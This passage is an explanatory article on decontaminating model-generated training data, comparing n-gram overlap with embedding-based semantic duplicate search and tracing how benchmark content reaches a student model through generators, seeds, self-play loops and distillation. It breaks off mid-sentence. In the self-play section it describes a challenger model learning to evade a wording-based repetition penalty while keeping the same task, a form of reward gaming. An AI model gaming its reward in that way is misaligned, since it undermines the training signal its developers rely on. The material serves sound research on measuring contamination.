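# Checking model-generated training questions for overlap with benchmarks using semantic similarity

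## What the check is for, and why matching words is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to score language models. Developers also need questions to train models on. Writing these by hand is slow and costs money, so developers now often have a language model write them. The model that writes the training questions is the generator, and the model that trains on them is the student, though one model may do both. After training, developers run the student on a benchmark and offer the score as evidence that it can solve problems it has not seen.

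That inference assumes that the test items are new to the student. If the generator has written a question equivalent to a test item, part of the score reflects what the student saw in training. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or equivalent material, in training data. Decontamination removes training items that overlap with a benchmark.

*CHIMERA* (2026) presents a compact set of synthetic reasoning questions and reports a typical check for overlap with two difficult tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and HLE (expert questions from many fields). The check found almost no shared runs of eight or thirteen words, and the paper concludes that the gains from training on its questions were unlikely to come from contamination. This conclusion follows only if a contaminating question would share such runs with the test item.

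The assumption of novelty can also fail before anyone generates a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from pre-training) by giving each one a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other items from the same test that were not in the prompt, along with their reference answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. A student model built on ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base starts out contaminated, however careful its later training is. The percentages count only complete, word-for-word reproductions, so they leave out anything the models had absorbed in other words.

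### Exact duplicates, semantic duplicates and topical neighbours

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, give the simplest formal definition: contamination occurs when the training set and the test set intersect, D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅. Read literally, this covers only items that appear in both sets in the same form. An invented example shows what it leaves out. Suppose a benchmark contains this question:

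> A bakery packs muffins in boxes of six. On Monday it fills 14 boxes and has 3 muffins left over. How many muffins did it bake?

The answer is 14 × 6 + 3 = 87. Suppose the training data contains the instruction "Solve step by step" followed by the same three sentences, with different line breaks. This is an exact duplicate, meaning a training item that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting.

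A second training question reads, "After Monday's baking a shop had 14 full cartons of muffins, half a dozen to the carton, and 3 loose ones. What was the day's total?" It shares almost no phrases with the benchmark question, but a student that has learned to solve it can solve the benchmark question too. A training item like this is a semantic duplicate: its wording differs from the test item's, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

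A third question is: "A bakery sells muffins at $2.50 each and takes 10% off orders of more than 20. What does an order of 24 cost?" It also involves a bakery and muffins, but the solution is different. It is a topical neighbour, which is a training item that covers the same subject as a test item without giving away its solution. Removing all topical neighbours would remove whole subjects from the training data, and training on a subject before being tested on it is ordinary preparation.

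Whether two questions are semantic duplicates depends on how they are solved rather than how they are worded, so some cases are disputed. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe two age puzzles in GSM8K, one in the test set and one in the training set. In one, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the other, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both puzzles ask for the sum of the other two people's present ages. Only the names and numbers differ, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether this counts as contamination.

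Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a broader definition of a duplicate. They include a training problem that is strictly more general than the test problem, and also one that has a different statement but the same algorithm. They exclude a training problem that covers only part of the test problem. In one of their pairs, the benchmark task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string, and the training task is to find the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of an array. Scoring each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the benchmark task into the training task. Someone who thinks this translation is the hard part will not want to call the pair duplicates.

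### How n-gram overlap works

Most published checks look for shared strings. The usual tool is n-gram overlap, which flags two texts that share a run of n consecutive words. It works as follows:

1. Put both texts into a common form: lower case, no punctuation, split into words at the spaces.
2. List every run of n words in each test item. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them.
3. Store these runs in an index that allows fast lookup.
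4. Slide a window of n words through each training text and look up every run.
5. If any run is in the index, flag the training text, and delete either the whole text or the passage around the match.

OpenAI set the pattern for these checks with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the team searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test set. They removed each match along with a 200-character window around it, and discarded any document that this split into more than ten pieces. They ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, because most of those were legal boilerplate or common phrases. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, but OpenAI didn't retrain the model because that would have cost too much.

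For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead of words and ran the check after training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team deleted all spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, then drew three random 50-character stretches from each test item. If any stretch occurred in a training example, the team marked the item as contaminated, and it then recomputed the score without the marked items. The report states that a small difference between the two texts is enough to hide a match, and that nobody explicitly checked the post-training data, the much smaller set that shapes the model after pre-training. Developers now use many model-written questions in post-training.

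The method has changed little since. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed what seven large developers disclose and found n-gram sizes between 10 and 20. Every method the developers named compares strings. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions semantic filtering, and it doesn't name a method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the institute Ai2, describes a pipeline that samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals. The later steps depend on an initial hit, so a text that shares no run with a test item never reaches them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses a similar index with runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers list synthetic data built from benchmark problems among the ways test items get into training data. They report that contamination, measured by shared wording, is rare, at most 0.026% of documents in any part of their data.

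### What a rewording does to the rule

The best-known problem in GSM8K begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the problem is to find her daily earnings (9 × 2 = 18 dollars). Yang and colleagues had a language model reword it. The new version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and changes "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" to "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily". The names, numbers, order of events and answer are unchanged.

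The original has 52 words and therefore 40 runs of 13 words, none of which occurs in the rewording. The longest runs the two texts share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each. GPT-4's rule needs a shared stretch of 50 characters once spaces are removed, and the longest here is "muffinsforherfriends", at 20. Both rules therefore pass the reworded question as clean, even though a student that trains on it has the whole solution.

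Catching this pair by shortening n would mean reducing it to four, and at that length ordinary English produces matches everywhere. False matches occur even at much longer lengths. Yang and colleagues show two different questions in group theory that both end in the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Including the option letters, the questions share a run of 12 words, so a 10-word rule would flag them. The *K2-Horizon* team raised n from their tool's default of five tokens to eight, so that a match would need a longer overlap.

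A search can also allow small differences within a run, which helps a little. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searched a large corpus for ten-token stretches from 2,564 test problems. Exact matching flagged 338 problems (13.2%), and a softer search that accepts similar strings added 36 (1.4%). The softer search still compares short stretches of text, so it could have missed many reworded items.

### How little string matching removes

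Yang and colleagues measured the failure on sets of 200 text pairs, half of them true matches and half random. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates that the method flags). On verbatim items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, a 10-word rule did well. On reworded or translated items it scored zero every time. However, the procedure for rewording items has the language model try again whenever a detector still recognises the result, so the rewordings are designed to escape detection. The zero scores show that escape is easy, but they don't measure how often it happens by accident.

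Naturally occurring duplicates are better evidence on that point. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of two programming benchmarks, CodeForces (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises). They used embeddings (lists of numbers that place related texts close together) to find candidate pairs and a language model to judge them. They then ran published decontamination pipelines and standard baselines on the confirmed pairs. The best single method removed 6.52% of the CodeForces pairs.

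| Source | Method | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10-word overlap | MMLU items, verbatim | F1 between 0.82 and 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10-word overlap | MMLU items, reworded in English or translated into Chinese | F1 of 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10-word overlap | HumanEval items, rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript | F1 of 0 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | best single standard method | CodeForces, confirmed duplicates | 6.52% removed |
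| Spiesberger and colleagues | all standard methods together | CodeForces, confirmed duplicates | 10.87% removed |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | all standard methods together | MBPP, confirmed duplicates | 0.57% removed |

The study's percentages are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered some of this data with an n-gram tool, so some of the duplicates had already survived one string check. The same methods would presumably remove more from raw data, but the low figure is the relevant one for anyone whose data has been through the usual cleaning.

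The other feature is the wide definition of a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted their pairs by form, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm, so a comparison of wording could not be expected to find them. Near-verbatim restatements made up 15.3% and paraphrases in the same language 9.9%. Even if only these last two groups counted as duplicates, and every pair the methods removed came from them, more than half of the two groups would have survived. In the MBPP sample, only 2.2% of the pairs were near-verbatim, which fits the much lower removal rate there.

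*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) applied a 13-gram filter to textbooks written by a model, and noted that the filter does not rule out paraphrased leakage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that gathers candidates by similarity and has a language model verify each one, on the grounds that synthetic data can absorb paraphrases and translations that string matching misses.

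### Overlap, score and ability

Even a search that found every semantic duplicate would establish only whether the training questions overlap with the benchmark. We would still need to find out separately whether the overlap raised the score and whether the model's ability extends beyond the benchmark.

Overlap does not necessarily raise a score. In the GPT-3 study, the n-gram rule marked 94% of the examples in DROP, a reading-comprehension test, as overlapping with the training data. The team checked the matching documents and found only the source passages, with none of the questions or answers. Since the test supplies the passage anyway, having seen it in training helps a model very little. Cheng and colleagues report that some researchers reserve the word contamination for overlap that improves performance. Comparing texts alone cannot show whether duplicates raised a score. That requires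 comparing scores, ideally those of a student model trained with the duplicates and one trained without them.

A gain may also be real but narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some benchmark items can raise accuracy on the benchmark's other items while scores on related benchmarks mostly stay flat, which they call shallow generalisation. Testing how broadly an ability generalises therefore requires a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability whose items were not duplicated in training. Holding back part of the original benchmark is not enough, because the held-back items come from the same source and follow the same patterns as the duplicated ones.

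## How benchmark content reaches the student through a generator

Even if a developer keeps every benchmark file out of the training pipeline, the generator can still introduce test content into the student's training data. The generator may have memorised test items. It may also work from example questions that already restate them, arrive at the same simple task independently, or follow a prompt that describes the benchmark's style of question. Each of these routes leaves questions similar to test items in the training data, where a search can find them. Some evidence suggests that benchmark knowledge can also pass through outputs that resemble no test question.

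The way to prevent overlap depends on its cause. Switching to a generator that has never seen the benchmark removes the memorised items, but the new generator will still copy a contaminated example question and write the obvious beginner's exercises.

### Questions the generator has memorised

A language model writes text that resembles its training data, and sometimes it reproduces a training item with small changes. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, measured this for post-training data. They used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's turn in a conversation. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training, so a model given just the marker that opens a user's turn tends to continue with the kind of question it met at that stage.

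Their main experiment used OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data:

1. Give the model only the opening markers and let it write whatever comes next, usually a question with an answer. Repeat this a million times.
2. Compute an embedding for each generated text and for each of the 939,000 question-and-answer examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate worked examples.
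3. For each generated text, find the training example with the highest similarity.
4. Count the text as memorised if that similarity is at least 0.95, a value the team chose by reading samples at different levels.

For comparison, Barbero and colleagues matched 100,000 generated texts by edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Google had used a cut-off of 0.9 on a similar measure for Gemini 2.5. By that standard, OLMo 2 had memorised almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extracted data by a factor of at least ten.

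One of their pairs shows where the difference comes from. OLMo 2 generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with 5184 as option E. A training example asks for the same value and also has 5184 as option E, but its four wrong options are different. The working is almost identical. The embedding similarity is 0.986 and the edit-distance similarity is 0.699, so the pair counts as unrelated under the string measure.

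The tenfold figure does not measure how much an n-gram filter would miss. Edit distance compares whole texts, so it penalises every changed option and every difference in length. An n-gram rule flags any pair that shares one long enough run of words. The two versions of this question have the same opening sentence, so an eight-word rule would flag them. The figure also depends on two cut-offs that people picked by judgement, on scales that don't correspond.

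Models readily reproduce questions they have memorised, even questions from reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for correct answers and never trains it to reproduce the questions. Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained in this way on public data, and found word-for-word copies of training questions. One was to find the quotient when 3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2 is divided by 3z + 2. The model wrote out the question, worked through the division and gave the right answer. For some training questions, the probability that the model would produce the exact text rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ after it, an increase the team could not explain.

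The extracted texts also work as training data. The team fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original examples. The model trained on extracted texts scored higher on GSM8K (78.5% against 73.8%) but lower on MATH, a set of competition problems (17.1% against 20.8%). It scored much lower on a test of following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%), perhaps because few of the extracted texts exercised that skill. A student can therefore learn much of what the generator learned from its data, even though the student's developer never had that data.

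The team compared the generated texts with post-training data, not test sets, so these results don't measure benchmark leakage directly. But if that data contains test items, the method does nothing to keep them out of the generated texts. Baidu's ERNIE base model can reproduce most of GSM8K, so a generator built on it could write out the test items. Barbero and colleagues also noticed that training examples were reproduced more often when similar texts had appeared in earlier stages of training, or when the same problem appeared in several versions. Popular benchmark questions fit this description well, because people copy and adapt them across the web.

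The prompt also affects how closely the output matches the training data. The average similarity between a generated text and its nearest training example was 0.892 when the prompt was the full opening of the chat template, and 0.857 when it was only the marker that starts a document. Some developers produce training data with the bare template, a technique known as Magpie, but most ask for something specific, such as a new geometry problem for high-school students. Barbero and colleagues did not test how often such requests reproduce a memorised question.

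### Seed questions that already restate the test

Many developers give the generator existing questions, called seeds, and ask for variations or for more of the same kind. The seeds usually come from the benchmark's own training split, which its creators publish for this purpose. Using it breaks no rule, but it is safe only if the training and test splits are really separate.

The MATH benchmark has about 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, and the two sets overlap slightly. Yang and colleagues found 79 test problems (1.6%) that are reworded in the training set. For example, the test problem "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" has the same answer, 81, as the training problem "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

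Larger collections can contain such pairs and add more. MathInstruct, a training set of 262,000 items that draws on MATH, restates 769 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, or 15.4%. The 79 pairs inside MATH would account for only about a tenth of these, and most of the rest presumably came from the collection's other material. A developer who uses MathInstruct as a seed set therefore starts with far more overlap than one who uses MATH alone.

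Generating questions from seeds multiplies any overlap the seeds already have with the benchmark. If a developer asks for 20 variations of each MATH training problem, the result is 150,000 questions, and up to 1,580 of them come from a seed that restates a test problem. Some of these will change the numbers, asking about multiples of 13 or four-digit numbers, for example, and it is disputed whether such questions are duplicates. Others will change only the wording, which makes them duplicates by any definition.

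Comparing the 7,500 seed questions with a test set takes less work than comparing the 150,000 generated questions. But the generated questions still have to be checked, because a variation of a clean seed can restate a test item.

Seeds also appear in systems that otherwise let a model write its own training questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system that shows the generator a few human-written questions as examples and trains the student on a mixture of generated and human-written questions. A contaminated seed in such a system reaches the student both directly and through the generated questions modelled on it.

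### Simple tasks that many people would write

Some of HumanEval's 164 tasks are common exercises in introductory programming courses. A generator that produces thousands of short programming tasks is likely to produce some of the same ones, whether or not it was trained on HumanEval.

CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming instructions that OpenAI's model Davinci-003 wrote. Yang and colleagues found that it restates 21 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. In one pair, the two descriptions and solutions are:

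| | Description | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | "sum_to_n is a function that sums numbers from 1 to n" | a single line that sums a range |
| CodeAlpaca | "Create a code that summation of all numbers between 1 to n" | a loop that adds each number to a running total |

The descriptions have little in common apart from "numbers" and a few small words, and the programs look different. A student that has learned to write either program can pass the test.

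Nobody can tell from this pair whether Davinci-003 remembered the task or thought of it independently. HumanEval was already public when OpenAI released the model. On the other hand, adding up the numbers from 1 to n is among the first things a programming student learns to do with a loop. Other sets in which Yang and colleagues looked for restated test items give some context:

| Training set | Items in the set | Benchmark | Test items restated | Share of benchmark |
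|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
| The Stack (part) | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| RedPajama (part) | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% |
| MATH training split | 7,500 | MATH test split | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |
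| MathInstruct | 262,000 | MATH test split | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

The Stack and RedPajama rows come from collections of public code, most of it written without HumanEval in mind. Their rates are in the same range as those of the generated sets, which fits the idea that simple tasks recur independently, although public repositories may also contain adapted copies of the benchmark. The rate for MMLU is much lower. Its questions often depend on one particular fact, and two writers are less likely to choose the same fact.

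A rough calculation shows how much overlap chance alone can produce. Suppose there are M possible short programming tasks and the generator picks each of its N questions from them at random, all equally likely. The probability that a given test task turns up at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/M).

With N = 20,000, a value of M around 146,000 gives CodeAlpaca's 12.8%. If the developer generated 100,000 questions instead, about half of the benchmark would turn up. Real generators don't sample tasks evenly. They repeat popular ones, so the obvious exercises appear early and the unusual ones may never appear. In the table, Evol-Instruct-Code is almost four times as large as CodeAlpaca but restates fewer HumanEval tasks. Its method has a model rewrite tasks to make them more complex, which probably moves them away from short exercises.

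The CodeAlpaca count is probably too low. For each HumanEval task, Yang and colleagues retrieved only the most similar item in CodeAlpaca and had GPT-4 decide whether it was a restatement. But embeddings place texts close together for many reasons, including shared vocabulary and subject, so the most similar item may not be the duplicate. Suppose CodeAlpaca also contained a task to add up the first n even numbers, with a function name and examples laid out as in HumanEval. That task could rank above the real duplicate. GPT-4 would correctly reject it, and the search would move on without checking the duplicate in second place.

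The method counts each test task at most once. If CodeAlpaca contained thirty versions of the task of summing 1 to n, they would add only one to the total. The figure of 21 therefore counts affected test tasks, not how many of the 20,000 training items a developer would have to remove. Wrong decisions by GPT-4 could make the count too high or too low.

Besides CodeAlpaca, Yang and colleagues cite Phi-1, a small programming model that Microsoft trained partly on generated textbooks and exercises. Its developers also found generated items that resembled HumanEval tasks but had no n-gram overlap with them.

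### Prompts that describe the test

Developers want their students to do well on known benchmarks, so they often ask the generator for questions of the same type. One example is *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta that trains models to answer questions using a search engine. Its generator receives a document and an instruction to write a question that takes exactly n steps, or hops, to answer. A two-hop question might name a film and ask where its director was born. The default mixture has one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions in the proportions 4:3:2:1.

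The team then tested the student on seven sets of factual questions. Three contain one-hop questions, and the other four (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) contain multi-hop questions. The generator and the student both search a copy of English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the facts in several of these tests.

The training and benchmark questions are therefore of the same kind and come from the same source. In one case, the generator received a passage about the businessman Robert Holmes à Court and produced a question about which university he graduated from in 1962 with a degree in agricultural science. Someone writing a test question from that passage might easily have picked the same fact. Such coincidences should be rarer for questions with more hops, because each additional hop multiplies the number of possible chains.

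Most of the generated questions will at most be similar in topic to test items, and a shared format does not make them contamination. But the prompt concentrates the generator's output in the small region of possible questions where the test items also lie, which makes M smaller in the calculation above.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which also trains on open-ended requests, shows that a match in style can accompany a large gain for reasons other than duplication. The paper prints the generator's prompt, which lists the kinds of request to write: emails and stories, explanations, advice, planning, analysis, code and so on. The prompt limits mathematics and logic to about one request in six. AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the benchmarks, covers writing, personal advice, planning and other everyday requests. The smaller student's score on it rose from 6.22 to 28.56, by far its largest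 gain on an open-ended test.

Such requests have no single correct answer, so a duplicate would help the student less than it would in arithmetic, and practice with the format could explain much of the improvement. The same student's average on seven mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 44.31 to 51.20, with a prompt that kept mathematics to a small share of the data. Restated test items are not an obvious explanation for that gain, although nobody has ruled them out.

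### When the student writes its own questions

*Dr. Zero* and *J-Zero* belong to a family of methods in which one base model supplies both the generator and the student. The best-known is R-Zero. Its developers call the generator the challenger and the student the solver. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, describe the loop as follows:

1. Make two copies of the base model, one as challenger and one as solver.
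2. Have the challenger write a question and the solver answer it several times. Take the most common answer as correct, and let s be the share of attempts that agree with it.
3. Train the challenger with a reward that is highest at s = 1/2, where the solver is least certain. Subtract a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch.
4. Have the trained challenger write a large pool of questions, and keep those with s between 0.3 and 0.8.
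5. Train the solver on the questions that remain, with the most common answer as the label. Then go back to step 2 with the new solver.

Other systems change parts of this scheme. In *Dr. Zero* the challenger supplies an answer along with each question. If k of the solver's n attempts match that answer, the challenger's difficulty reward is (n − k)/(n − 1), or zero if all attempts match or none do. *J-Zero* adds a third model that scores the solver's responses, and rewards the challenger when those scores are low. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) compares two more systems, Absolute Zero and Agent0. In Absolute Zero a single model proposes and solves tasks that a program can check by running code, and in Agent0 the solver also has tools.

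Developers often describe these methods as learning from "zero data", meaning that no person wrote questions for this stage of training. But the base model was already trained on a large part of the web. If that text included GSM8K, both copies of the model start out contaminated, and searching the generated questions can show only whether the loop added more test content.

The reward even tends to hide what the model has already memorised. Suppose the base model has memorised the problem about Janet's ducks and its answer, and the challenger writes the problem out. The solver answers 18 on every attempt, so s = 1. The challenger gets no reward, and the filter in step 4 discards the question. The test items that the model answers most reliably are therefore the least likely to stay in the pool. A search of the final training set could find no overlap even if the model had memorised the entire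 benchmark.

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 88.63% on GSM8K before any self-training and 92.42% after R-Zero. Searching the pool of generated questions can't explain the first score, because the model had not yet trained on them. It can't fully explain the 3.8-point gain either, because training on new questions may make the model better at producing answers it had already memorised. Checking for such memorisation would require searching the pretraining data, which Alibaba has not published for Qwen3, or testing the base model directly for memorised items.

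R-Zero penalises repeated questions using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. It groups questions with similar wording and penalises each one in proportion to its group's size. Li and colleagues took 200 questions from the filtered pool of the fifth round and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, group them by what they ask and how one would solve them. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. BLEU had split the largest type into 22 separate groups. If these groups were equal in size, each question would receive about one twenty-second of the penalty it should.

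The questions become more concentrated in a few types as the loop continues. The five largest types accounted for 17% of the questions in round one and 69% by round five. Yue and colleagues saw a related pattern when they adapted R-Zero to search questions, where 95.6% of a sample of 500 needed only one hop.

A penalty based on wording has the same weakness as an n-gram check. The challenger learns to avoid it by changing names, numbers and notation while keeping the underlying task the same. This could either reduce or increase overlap with the benchmark. A pool with few types of question covers fewer test items, but if one of those types matches a test item, the solver practises it hundreds of times. A search that reports only the number of affected test items will understate this.

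Many of the questions are also defective. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of R-Zero's questions valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that the filter kept, the share was even lower, at 27.6%. A question that copies a test item but omits a necessary condition can be very similar to the item and still teach the student a wrong answer. A count of close matches may therefore overstate how much they helped the student.

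*Dr. Zero* and *J-Zero* report no comparison between the generated questions and the test sets, and neither does the main text of *Questioning the Questions*. The checks they describe look for repetition within the pool of generated questions. In *J-Zero*, for example, Chu and colleagues compute BLEU only between requests in the same batch.

The missing check would not be hard to add. Li and colleagues propose replacing the BLEU penalty with one in which a frozen copy of the base model compares two generated questions. It counts them as repeats if they have the same mathematical setup and ask for the same thing, even if the wording or numbers differ. With this penalty, the five largest question types made up only 24% of the questions in round five. Comparing generated questions with test items in the same way would be a search for semantic duplicates, in a fairly broad sense.

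### Benchmark knowledge in unrelated outputs

All the routes described so far end with a training question that resembles a test item. Two studies from the same university suggest that benchmark content can reach the student without such a question. Both use distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher, and here the teacher is the generator.

In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) deliberately trained teacher models on the test items of GPQA-Diamond. They then trained students on different questions, from either MedMCQA (medical exams) or RACE (reading comprehension). The students learned by distillation, matching the numerical scores the teacher gave to each answer option. A tiny version of BERT, an old and small language model, scored 25.76% on GPQA with ordinary training, about the same as guessing among four options. It scored 73.94% after distillation on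 MedMCQA and 69.16% after distillation on RACE.

A similarity search would have found very little overlap. Only 47 question pairs between MedMCQA and GPQA had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and only two pairs between RACE and GPQA did. These pairs are too few to explain a gain of more than 40 points.

This setting differs greatly from most uses of generated questions because the student saw the teacher's full scores for each option, which carry far more information than a written answer. Developers who buy text from a commercial model usually don't get these scores. The effect was also much smaller in newer models. A three-billion-parameter Llama student reached 39.39% with a contaminated teacher of the same size.

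Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether text alone can carry benchmark content from teacher to student. They trained teachers on GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions used for the final test. Each teacher then produced two kinds of text: 3,000 number sequences, and responses to 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. Two Qwen and two Gemma students trained on one kind of text or the other. Their average GPQA-Diamond score rose from 26.25% to 29.42% after training on number sequences, and to 31.06% after training on Dolly responses.

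If the effect is real, no check that compares questions can detect it, since a list of numbers does not resemble a chemistry question. But almost any further training might also raise a student's score by a few points, for instance by making the way it gives its answers more consistent. To test this, Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, with a clean teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The last column below gives the difference as a number of test questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has 1,172.

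| Benchmark | Text from the teacher | Score before | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher | Difference between teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | number sequences | 26.26% | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 points (3 questions) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Dolly responses | 26.26% | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 points (10 questions) |
| ARC-Challenge | number sequences | 50.00% | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 points (104 questions) |
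| ARC-Challenge | Dolly responses | 50.00% | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 points (94 questions) |

On GPQA with number sequences, more than half of the student's gain also appeared with the clean teacher. The remaining gain is three questions, probably from a single run, because the team used one training seed for most of its experiments. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.5 points. The three-question difference is well within one standard error, and the ten-question difference for Dolly responses is only slightly larger than one.

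The Dolly result may not require a hidden signal. The teacher's responses are ordinary prose and may contain facts or habits of reasoning that the teacher picked up from GPQA, which would still be leakage. Only the number sequences rule out this explanation, and the evidence from them is the weakest.

The ARC differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions. However, the ARC teacher trained only on the benchmark's training split, not on the test items. Whatever it passed on was knowledge of the task, such as how to handle multiple-choice science questions, and Mansurov and colleagues say this should not count as contamination. The effect did not extend to the Gemma students, whose ARC scores changed by less than 0.2 points with number sequences. The larger one was already at 89.42% and had little room to improve, but the smaller one started at 77.82%, not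 far above the larger Qwen student, which gained three points.

Earlier work on the transfer of traits through number sequences found that the teacher and student had to share a base model. Qwen3-0.6B does not share one with its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, yet it gained slightly more on GPQA than the student that was the same size as the teacher. Either the earlier condition is too strict or part of the gain has a more ordinary cause.

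The *Data Laundering* result is well supported for students that learn from a teacher's scores, but it is still unclear whether it holds on GPQA for students that learn from text. To rule out benchmark content reaching a student through the generator, a developer needs a record of what the generator trained on or, if there is no such record, a second student for comparison, trained on the output of a generator known not to have trained on the benchmark. A better embedding or a lower similarity threshold is not enough to rule it out.

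## Building the similarity search

When a generator passes on a test item as a question, in whatever words, a similarity search has a chance of finding it, because it compares embeddings instead of runs of words. The search has five steps:

1. Choose the text that will stand for each item, such as the question alone or the question with its answer.
2. Run the same embedding model over both sets to get one embedding, or vector, per item.
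3. Normalise the vectors by dividing each one by its length.
4. For each test item, compute the cosine similarity to every training item and keep the closest few.
5. Summarise the similarities over the whole benchmark, and save the closest pairs so that someone can read them.

Similarity scores between the same two datasets can change considerably with the embedding model or the text chosen for embedding, so a reported score means little unless the report states both.

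### Choosing the text

Comparing only the questions is simplest and usually suits generated data. A benchmark may explain its answers in prose while the generator writes Python programs, so including the answers would lower the measured similarity between two versions of the same question.

Including the answer options helps when the question alone contains little information. For example, "Which of the following is true?" could belong to any subject. But the options can also make different questions look similar, as with the two group theory questions that shared the same options.

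For programming tasks, the choice depends on the form of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues split each MBPP task into its description and its solution when they searched pretraining data, where code often appears without a task description. They joined the description and solution when they searched instruction data, which pairs each prompt with a response. *IronLLM* (2026), the report on a small language model for robots, describes an embedding search of the fine-tuning data in which a match must agree with the benchmark item both in meaning and in what it asks for.

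Another option is to compare summaries of the solutions. *SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva et al., 2026) used a language model to summarise the main idea of each solution in at most 30 words, then measured how many words two summaries shared. The purpose was to collect related problems for a test of search methods, but the same summaries could help to find duplicates that have the same algorithm and a different story. This requires one language model call per item.

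Long texts need to be cut into chunks. Embedding models have a maximum input length, and many drop any text beyond it. The small English model all-mpnet-base-v2 cuts text off at 384 tokens by default, which is too short for some competition programming problems. Even when a long document fits, a single test question in the middle of it has little effect on the document's vector. Spiesberger and colleagues used chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. The 50-token minimum makes sense for web pages, but a developer who applied it to bare questions would discard "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?", the training problem that restates a MATH test item.

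### How an embedding model learns what is similar

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed number of values, for example 384 in some small models and 4,096 in some large ones. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a title and its article, or two paraphrases. The usual method is contrastive training:

1. Take a batch of pairs, say 16.
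2. Embed all the texts, and compute the similarity between the first text of each pair and the second text of every pair.
3. Adjust the network so that each text moves closer to its own partner and further from the other 15 candidates.

The loss, which training tries to make small, is for one text

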